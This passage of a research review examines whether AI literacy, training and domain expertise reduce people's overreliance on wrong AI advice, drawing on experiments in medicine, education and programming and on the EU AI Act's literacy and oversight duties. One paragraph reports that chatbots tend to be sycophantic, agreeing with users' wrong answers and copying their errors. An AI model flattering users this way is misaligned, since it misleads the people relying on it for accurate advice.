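Only one chart, in the appendix, accounts for whether the advice was correct. It compares switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. Among participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people with more background were better at choosing when to follow the AI, but the share could also rise if they started with more wrong answers to correct. The chart does not show how often each group followed the AI when it was wrong,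 which would settle the question.

### Self-assessment and explanations

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026), participants used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the US law school admission test and estimated how many they had got right. On average, they overestimated their scores, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

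That study measured literacy with SNAIL, a self-rating scale, so confidence may explain the result. People who tend to rate themselves highly will report good AI skills and also predict a good score, so the two answers could be related even if knowledge of AI affected neither. A knowledge test would help separate these possibilities. The result also doesn't measure overreliance, because people can misjudge their total score without accepting more wrong answers than others do. It is still a reason for concern, since people who think they are doing well have little reason to check. However, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people working with AI can be underconfident as well as overconfident, depending on the task and on how the AI presents its answers.

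*The Who in XAI*, by Ehsan and colleagues, found that people with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations, but for different reasons. Participants watched simulated robots explain their actions, some in words and one in numbers. People without the background tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence, while people with it thought the numbers could be useful for understanding or fixing the robot, even when they could not say what the numbers meant.

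For example, a chatbot might say it is 94% confident in a diagnosis. A patient might be impressed by the precision, and a programmer might assume the figure came from a meaningful calculation. Both could accept the diagnosis without knowing whether answers with that score are right 94% of the time. The study shows how experts could over-rely, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### Answers from a chatbot that is wrong

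In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured how people check a chatbot's answers, which most of this research leaves out. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, three right and three wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's answer was sometimes the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

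The researchers measured what they call chatbot literacy by asking participants to rate their familiarity with AI and chatbot terms on seven items. When the chatbot was wrong, participants with higher literacy were more likely to choose the correct answer (b = 0.41, p = 0.012). This means that a rise of one standard deviation in literacy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, which would raise a 40% chance of being right to about 50%.

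However, they were not clearly less likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answer (b = −0.15, p = 0.372). Both results are possible because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick one of the other two wrong ones. Literacy may have helped people find the right answer after they had rejected the chatbot's. The data can't establish this because the estimate for agreement is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about a 38% reduction in the odds of agreeing with the wrong answer to a 20% increase, a range that includes both a useful protective effect and no effect.

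The analysis may also hide part of the effect of literacy, because it adjusts for how much participants trusted chatbots and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its wrong answer. If AI literacy protects people by teaching them which questions are hard for a chatbot, adjusting for perceived difficulty removes that protection from the estimate. A model without these adjustments would be a better test of the total effect of literacy.

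Literacy did not clearly lead to more checking either. Participants with higher scores were somewhat more likely to visit websites other than AI tools, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.201). Many seemed to have a fixed habit, since 82 participants visited such sites for all six questions and 63 for none, whether or not the chatbot was right. Participants rated their own literacy after the task, and scores were higher among younger people and frequent chatbot users. The main models did not adjust for age or frequency of use, so either could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

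Older evidence for the common claim that low AI literacy raises overreliance is harder to interpret. *Guided By AI* (2024) cites a 2021 study in which people with low AI literacy were significantly more likely to choose medical treatments that matched an AI's suggestions. That would be overreliance only if the suggestions were bad.

### Why the findings conflict

Two differences between these studies stand out when their methods are set side by side.

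| Study | Measure of AI literacy | Outcome | Result for people with higher literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Mainly knowledge tests | Preferences, intentions and reported use | Mostly less receptive to AI |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Mainly familiarity and experience | Switching after right or wrong advice | More switching up to a point, then less |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-report | Accuracy of self-assessment | Less accurate |
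| Yazan and colleagues | Self-report | Correct answers and agreement when the chatbot is wrong | More correct answers, no clear difference in agreement |

Different measures of literacy do not fully explain the conflicting results. The two studies that used self-reports still disagreed, with higher literacy a disadvantage in one and an advantage in the other. Horowitz and Kahn also found a similar curve for familiarity, knowledge and experience, although these are quite different things. The choice of measure could still explain individual results, particularly the one from Fernandes and colleagues, because both their measure and their outcome depended on how highly people rated themselves.

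**Different outcomes** explain more of the disagreement, because the results do not really contradict one another. The same person could be unenthusiastic about AI, overestimate their score when they use it, and still find the right answer when a chatbot gives them a wrong one. Yazan and colleagues got a clear result for correct answers but an unclear one for agreement in a single experiment, with the same people and the same measure of literacy. Claims about reducing reliance have the same problem. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that higher literacy leads students to check and evaluate AI rather than use it less. If so, a study that counted only how often students used AI would miss the benefit.

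The studies measured different outcomes, which explains much of the apparent conflict between them but leaves very little evidence on whether low AI literacy raises overreliance. Only one of the four studies in the table separately reports what people did when the AI was wrong, and it had 199 participants.

Studies could also disagree because the relationship between AI literacy and reliance is curved and they recruited people from different parts of the curve. If people with middling literacy rely on AI most, reliance would rise with literacy in a study of beginners and fall in a study of more knowledgeable people. A study that compared only low-literacy and high-literacy groups might show no difference.

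The results from Tully and colleagues do not fit this curve well. They gave the same 25-question test to a representative American sample, whose median score was 13, and to an online sample, whose median was 19. If receptivity to AI followed the curve, it should fall less steeply with literacy in the lower-scoring sample, or even rise. Instead, it fell twice as steeply. This comparison does not rule out a curve, because the two samples considered different tasks and receptivity may not follow the same curve as switching. But the main evidence for a curve still comes from an index that mostly measures exposure to AI and an outcome that includes good decisions.

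In *Understanding Dual Pathways from AI Literacy to AI Reliance*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 508 people who used chatbots for health information. They distinguished cautious reliance, in which users engage critically with the chatbot, from thoughtless reliance, in which they accept its answers passively. Higher AI literacy was directly associated with more cautious reliance. But people with higher AI literacy also tended to see the chatbot as more transparent. This perception was associated with greater trust, which in turn was associated with less cautious and more thoughtless reliance.

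The two effects can partly cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra point of literacy directly adds 0.3 points of caution, while the increase in trust subtracts 0.2. The net gain is only 0.1, and a small study might find no effect. If a different chatbot made users feel that they understood it even better, the increase in trust might subtract 0.4 points, and more literate users would be less cautious overall.

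The survey is weak evidence that this happens. It collected all its data at one time, so it cannot show that literacy led to trust rather than the reverse. People who already trust chatbots may use them more and so learn more about them. Users also reported their own thoughtless reliance, and people who accept wrong answers without noticing are unlikely to report it accurately.

Tully and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy thought AI more capable and feared it less, which could make them more willing to believe it. But Verí describes a study of 800 adults in Israel in which people trusted generative AI less if they knew more about AI's effects on society or had more "epistemic knowledge", the researchers' term for knowing how to interpret what an AI produces and how far to believe it.

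This suggests that what people know about AI matters, as well as how much they know. As in the simple model of checking, knowing what AI does well can lead people to check less, while knowing how it fails can lead them to check more. Most literacy scores add the two kinds of knowledge together, so people with the same score could differ greatly in how many errors they accept. A training course could also raise its students' scores while making them more willing to believe a wrong answer.

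## Whether teaching AI literacy reduces overreliance

Teaching people about AI may reduce overreliance, but the evidence is limited and mixed. In an experiment with a short lesson about ChatGPT, students rejected many more correct answers and accepted slightly fewer wrong ones, though the small drop in accepted wrong answers could be due to chance. Longer lessons with practice look more promising, although their effect on accepting wrong advice is less clear.

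Surveys cannot show whether teaching AI literacy reduces overreliance, because people who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in ways that affect how they treat its answers. In a training experiment, researchers choose at random who gets the lesson, so the groups differ only by chance beforehand. If the trained group then accepts fewer wrong answers, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the lesson caused it. The improvement may not come from knowledge, though, because a lesson about AI errors also leads participants to expect them. They may be more careful for an hour without having learned anything they can use later.

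### A four-minute lesson about ChatGPT

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of high school to read one of two texts. Both introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer one also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave advice on using it. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

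They then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. A careful reader could have found the errors. For example, one puzzle gave four people's ages as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's working gave one person's age as 6.

| | Longer text (19 students) | Shorter text (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
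| Right advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The longer text nearly doubled the rejection of right advice, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.025). Acceptance of wrong advice fell, but not significantly. The paper reports p = 0.236 for this fall, which appears to be one-sided. The two-sided equivalent, comparable with the figure for right advice, would be about 0.47.

The study was too small to rule out an effect of the lesson on how often students followed wrong advice. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The estimate for right advice is also imprecise, with an interval from about 2 to 33 points. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds. This removed careless readers from only one group, which if anything should have made the lesson look more effective.

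The students may not have learned what they needed. Those who read the longer text reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. Perhaps they already knew that it makes mistakes. They also couldn't apply the advice about writing prompts, because they saw only screenshots.

Spending more time thinking did not clearly help either, because students who took longer over advice tended to reject more of it, whether it was right or wrong.

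Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which warning participants that a model performs worse on data unlike its training data significantly reduced overreliance. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), Chiang and Yin studied machine learning lessons for people without a technical background.

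Chiang and Yin's work predates ChatGPT, and people may treat a fluent chatbot differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. Their 2021 warning was also more specific than a general list of AI's failings, because it told people when to be suspicious and so gave them a reason to doubt only some of the advice.

### Suspicion and judgement

A lesson can reduce overreliance by making people more suspicious of all AI output, or by making them better at telling right output from wrong. If a study reports only how much wrong advice people accepted, readers can't tell which of these happened. Suppose an AI gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

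| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 66 |
| After a general warning | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 54 |
| After a lesson that improves judgement | 56 of 80 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 70 |

The warning lowers the user's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by 20 percentage points each. The user accepts four fewer wrong answers but also rejects 16 more right ones. If a study counted only accepted wrong answers, the warning would appear to reduce overreliance by 40%, as much as the better lesson does.

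The warning could still be worthwhile if rejecting a right answer leads to a few minutes of checking and accepting a wrong one could harm a patient. Avoiding four errors would then justify 16 unnecessary checks. If the two mistakes are equally serious, the warning does more harm than good.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates suspicion from judgement. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to AI advice by calling the share of right advice accepted the hit rate (H) and the share of wrong advice accepted the false alarm rate (F). The two measures are:

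d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes about 0.52. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong, and 0 means they can't. Bias, or c, measures how inclined they are to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. In the example, the warning leaves d′ at 0.52 and raises c from −0.26 to 0.26. The better lesson doubles d′ to 1.05.

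The same calculation on Puppart and Aru's group averages gives a d′ of about 0.73 for students who read the shorter text and 0.37 for those who read the longer one. Bias was about −0.51 in the first group and −0.15 in the second. The lesson therefore seems to have made students more suspicious without improving their judgement. It may even have worsened it, although with 36 students the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance.

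A general aversion to ChatGPT is a plausible explanation for Puppart and Aru's results. They doubt it because aversion should also have reduced acceptance of wrong advice. However, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 7 points, and the confidence interval includes a fall as large as the 18-point fall in acceptance of right advice.

Telling people to be sceptical may have the same drawback. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which participants classified images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. In the medical experiments that Vicente and Matute describe, however, warnings made participants less likely to take on an AI's biases. The findings are compatible, because a warning can lead people to accept fewer errors and still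 lower their overall performance if they also reject good advice.

Warnings may also affect people differently depending on what they already know. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that warning people about the risks of using language models for health information reduced their trust but did not generally make them more confident about when to rely on AI. Participants who scored higher on an objective measure of AI literacy did become more confident in their decisions, while those who scored lower lost more trust and gained no confidence. Although greater confidence does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, these results are consistent with warnings being most useful to people who know enough to act on them.

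People can also become more inclined to follow AI in general. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, more detailed advice led participants to follow the AI more often without judging it any better.

### Lessons with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, then practised in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. The exercises did not cover the science problems the researchers later used as a test.

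Two days later, 116 students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Of these students, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which students could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, and the researchers did not tell the students this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
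| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop students accepted far fewer of the bad prompts and only slightly fewer of the good ones, which is roughly the pattern a good lesson should produce. But the difference between those two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.228), and neither was the difference in d′ (0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, p = 0.150). There is firmer evidence that workshop students were better at judging the chatbot's answers. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been complete (p = 0.012).

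The workshop may also have taught students what to do after rejecting a prompt. Students without the training scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they accepted it, but workshop students did not score lower when they replaced one. People who reject AI output still have to find something better, and being suspicious of the output does not by itself help them do so.

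The study has weaknesses as a test of training. The school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may already have differed in science ability. The analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same student but apparently not for similarities between classmates, which could make the results look more certain than they are. Accepting a poor prompt is also only indirectly related to overreliance, because a student who accepts one may still catch the bad answer that follows.

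A different task provides stronger evidence that training can improve judgement. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a session that taught analysts to recognise five categories of visual flaw in AI-generated images. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished AI-generated images from real ones, rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), with only a small, non-significant shift towards calling images AI-generated. The small shift is encouraging because 50 of the 57 training images were AI-generated, which could have taught analysts to give that answer more often.

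The analysts had specific signs to look for, which chatbot users often lack. An invented court case, for example, can look exactly like a real one, so a course for lawyers might do better to teach which claims to look up, and where, than how to recognize a false citation by reading it.

Training users in prompting can also help by improving the advice they get. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to complete survival ranking tasks, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after training in prompting. After the training, the assistant copied fewer of the users' incorrect rankings, but its advice still included some of their errors.

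Participants received either general training or training focused on sycophancy, so the before-and-after comparison has no untrained group, and some of the improvement may have come from doing the task a second time. But if the effect is real, such training could lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without getting better at recognising them.

Lessons can also change which tasks people give to AI. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, reports a randomised trial among Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. Both lessons lowered people's intention to ask higher-risk questions and made no clear difference to their intention to ask lower-risk ones. This result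 concerns one part of overreliance, giving AI unsuitable tasks. However, the trial measured intentions, and people may behave differently when they are worried and cannot see a doctor.

Feeling more knowledgeable is a poor sign that a lesson has worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about language models rated their AI literacy at 55.2, compared with 51.4 for a control group, but the two groups scored almost the same on two questions about AI persuasion. Similarly, Clerc and colleagues found that students' answers to a questionnaire about AI were almost uncorrelated with their final scores (r = 0.01).

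What people learn from practice may not transfer to other material. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) propose having people debug an AI system so that they rely on it more appropriately, but point out that the system's performance on one set of data is an unreliable guide to its performance on another. Similarly, a user who has learned where one chatbot goes wrong may misjudge its successor, which can make different mistakes.

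### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Much longer training does not remove overreliance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. The physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

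The trial does not show that the training failed, because all the physicians had completed it and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so the gap in scores combines any harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from right ones. It also does not show whether training made physicians reject good advice.

A second trial suggests that trained physicians still lack information about which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of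 assessments by three different language models.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement came from an on-screen aid rather than more training. However, a physician who follows the traffic light is still relying on AI, and if all three models miss the same error as ChatGPT, the light could wrongly reassure them.

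### The duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes AI literacy a legal duty for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. Article 4 originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this wording with a weaker duty. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

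As of December 2026, the article requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but not to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the amending law, the previous, stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

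The EU AI Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition does not specifically mention the ability to tell whether a particular output is right.

Article 14 addresses automation bias directly, but only for high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and must supply them in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias.

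The 2026 amendments postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of certain regulated products. For the second group, the Commission may limit the requirement where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

The evidence does not support relying on either duty to prevent overreliance. An employer could probably comply with Article 4 by running a course, without checking whether staff accept fewer wrong answers afterwards. However, the European Commission warned in guidance issued under the old wording that just asking staff to read a system's instructions may be ineffective, and Puppart and Aru's results give some support to that warning. As for Article 14, people can be aware of automation bias and still show it. If awareness makes overseers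 suspicious of everything, they may also reject more good recommendations, which could leave the people affected worse off.

There is still a reasonable case for training. The workshop and image-spotting results are encouraging, and the trials are too few and too small to show that AI literacy courses do not work. An employer could test its own course by randomly choosing which staff take it first, then giving everyone the same mix of right and wrong AI outputs and counting how many of each they accept.

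## Domain expertise and familiarity with the task

People who know a subject well tend to accept fewer of AI's mistakes about it. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence about AI literacy, because several medical experiments recorded what clinicians did when the advice was wrong. Expertise is only partial protection, though. In an experiment with mammograms, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's advice was wrong. In some other studies, experts also rejected more good advice than beginners did.

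### Unaided accuracy and error detection

Expertise can protect people from an AI's mistakes in two ways. The first is unaided accuracy. Experts are more often right without advice, so they would less often have made the AI's mistake anyway. The second is error detection. Experts may be better at noticing that the answer in front of them is wrong. For example, a cardiologist might read a heart trace correctly before looking at the computer's diagnosis, or might be unsure at first and then see that the diagnosis does not fit the trace.

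Agreement with wrong advice combines the two. Suppose m is the share of wrong-advice cases in which a person would have made the AI's mistake alone, and s is their switch fraction in the other cases. If people who have already made the mistake stick with it, then:

agreement with wrong advice = m + (1 − m) × s

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Person | m | s | Agreement with wrong advice | Added by the AI |
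|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 40% | 50% | 70% | 30 points |
| Expert who makes fewer mistakes alone | 10% | 50% | 55% | 45 points |
| Expert who is better at spotting the AI's mistakes | 40% | 25% | 55% | 15 points |

Both experts end up with the same share of wrong answers, and a researcher who measured only agreement would see no difference between them. But the expert who makes few mistakes alone switches answers as readily as the beginner, and bad advice harms this expert the most because they start with more right answers.

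Much of people's agreement with an AI's wrong suggestions can come from mistakes they would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians diagnosed simulated patients with or without seeing suggestions that an AI generated either way. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who did not see it. These rates imply that seeing the suggestion changed about 28% of the answers that would otherwise have differed from it, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

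### Mammograms and heart traces

The best-known figures on expertise come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

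| Radiologists | Right ratings after a right suggestion | Right ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Most of that difference was between the moderately and very experienced groups. The moderately experienced radiologists did only five percentage points better than the inexperienced group, whose 11 members had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

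The experiment cannot show whether the experienced radiologists spotted more of the wrong suggestions or just knew the right rating more often, because nobody rated mammograms without a suggestion. The similar scores after right suggestions do not settle this, since an inexperienced radiologist could have reached 80% largely by copying. For the same reason, the drop from about 80% to 20% includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not apply directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

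An older experiment with heart traces did include an unaided phase. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 15 junior doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other specialties each read the same 100 traces three times. They read them once with no computer diagnosis, once with a single diagnosis that was wrong for half the traces, and once with four diagnoses to choose from.

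When given a single diagnosis, the cardiology trainees accepted 89.6% of the right ones and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The other trainees accepted 87.5% and 42.3%. The difference for wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), which is unsurprising with 15 doctors in each group. *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018), which appears to analyse the same 9,000 readings, reports that a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others.

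The signal detection measures used earlier for AI literacy lessons give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.76 for the cardiology trainees and 1.34 for the others. Their bias towards accepting advice was similar, at −0.38 and −0.48. The cardiology trainees therefore seem to have been better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the computer. But sensitivity doesn't separate skill at reading traces unaided from skill at spotting the computer's errors either. A doctor who ignored the computer and always read the trace correctly would have perfect sensitivity without ever checking a wrong diagnosis from the computer.

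Other studies give more mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a review, found 11 studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. In four of them experts followed the advice less often than novices, and in seven there was no clear relationship. Part of the reason may be that experts reject more wrong advice but also accept more right advice than novices, which could leave their overall agreement with the AI no different. The published version of the review (2026) looks separately at wrong advice and cites studies in which experts were less likely to follow it.

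### Studies that separate the two effects

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, measured unaided accuracy and training in the same people. They asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration (skin damage from moisture). Participants judged six images alone and then six with AI recommendations, three of which were wrong. The researchers did not warn them that the recommendations could be wrong.

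Participants with certified training in wound care agreed with 29.1% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 45.8% for those without it. The question was essentially yes or no, so someone who guessed would have agreed with half of the wrong recommendations, and untrained participants did little better than that.

Kücking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the effect of training among people with the same unaided accuracy, also accounting for profession, gender, age and how useful people found the system. Training was still associated with 12.5 points less agreement with wrong advice (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 19.6). With the same training, a participant who judged all six images correctly alone would agree with wrong advice about 12 points less than one who judged three correctly. Training and unaided accuracy therefore both seem to have protected people against wrong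 advice.

But six images give only a rough measure of ability, so some of the apparent effect of training may still reflect differences in unaided accuracy. People who seek out a wound care certificate may also be more careful to begin with.

A study of brain scans separates the effects more simply, because its groups performed almost equally well without AI on the scans where the AI gave a false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. The table shows how often readers called the false-alarm scans unremarkable, out of 30 readings per group.

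| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 |

Unaided accuracy cannot explain this pattern, because the inexperienced readers were as accurate as the very experienced ones without the AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers changed their ratings, while the number of unremarkable ratings from very experienced readers stayed the same. The result is striking but fragile, since the 30 readings per group came from only about three people.

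Another way to isolate error detection is to count only the cases in which a person was right before the AI misled them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with help from a working AI model. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

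The experts abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, and changed from wrong to right in 29. Their estimates were still closer to the truth on average with AI, although it pushed slightly more cases to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right one. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among cases where it could have misled them. However, some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI, and the experiment had no control group to measure how often.

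More experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up through four levels of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. But this measure combines reliance on good and bad advice, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced pathologists may be making too little use of accurate advice.

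### Experts who reject good advice

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities in four diagnostic studies. It reports a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the samples it describes add up to 314 people. Clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis.

The researchers used two ratios. The first covers clinicians who started with the right answer and then got wrong advice, and compares how often they gave in with how often they held firm. The second covers clinicians who started with a wrong answer and then got right advice, and compares how often they rejected it with how often they accepted it. Both are odds ratios, so a value of 0.2 in the first means only very roughly that clinicians gave in once for every five times they held firm. The table gives the ratios, with 95% confidence intervals,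 for the studies of heart traces (21 people) and endoscopy videos (274 people). The heart trace figures are for advice without an explanation.

| Clinicians | Giving in to wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Heart traces, novices | 0.62 (0.26–1.48) | 0.51 (0.31–0.84) |
| Heart traces, experts | 0.13 (0.04–0.41) | 3.80 (1.71–8.42) |
| Endoscopy, trainees | 0.28 (0.21–0.36) | 1.67 (1.36–2.06) |
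| Endoscopy, specialists | 0.20 (0.17–0.23) | 1.97 (1.76–2.20) |

Experts gave in less than novices in both studies, but the confidence intervals overlap. Experts reading heart traces rejected far more correct advice than novices did, which is the clearest difference in the table. In the study of spinal X-rays, specialists gave in to wrong advice more than junior doctors did, but only seven orthopaedic doctors took part.

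These ratios do not measure error detection alone. A novice's correct first answer may have been a lucky guess, which the novice has little reason to defend. Experts probably make most of their mistakes on hard cases, where correct advice is also harder to recognise, so they could look more stubborn than they are.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) suggests that senior doctors are not always better at choosing which AI advice to reject. Among doctors who first disagreed with the AI, professors accepted its diagnosis in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for senior residents (doctors in the later years of specialist training) and 80% for junior residents. But the professors' rejections were no more accurate than the senior residents' in this small sample. When professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in 11 of 26 cases,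 compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents.

Self-confidence, the obvious explanation for such rejections, does not fit every result. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports on doctors examining images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was right (p = 0.042), and the experts who did so were not defending their first judgement. Non-experts were more likely to use a right suggestion to correct a mistake.

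### Programming students

Among programming students, knowledge of the subject had almost the opposite effect. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python programming problems, each with a chatbot's recommendation. The chatbot was right on eight problems and wrong on six. Before starting, students rated their programming literacy (what they knew) and programming self-efficacy (how confident they were in their ability).

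| Students' self-rating | Correlation with appropriate reliance | Correlation with underreliance | Correlation with overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming literacy | 0.37 | −0.44 | Not significant |
| Programming self-efficacy | 0.33 | −0.31 | Not significant |

In a study by Pitts and colleagues, students who rated themselves as better programmers rejected good advice less often, but there was no clear sign that they accepted bad advice less often. Their higher appropriate reliance could therefore have come largely from accepting correct recommendations. Pitts and colleagues interpret programming literacy as protection against flawed advice, but their results on overreliance do not establish this.

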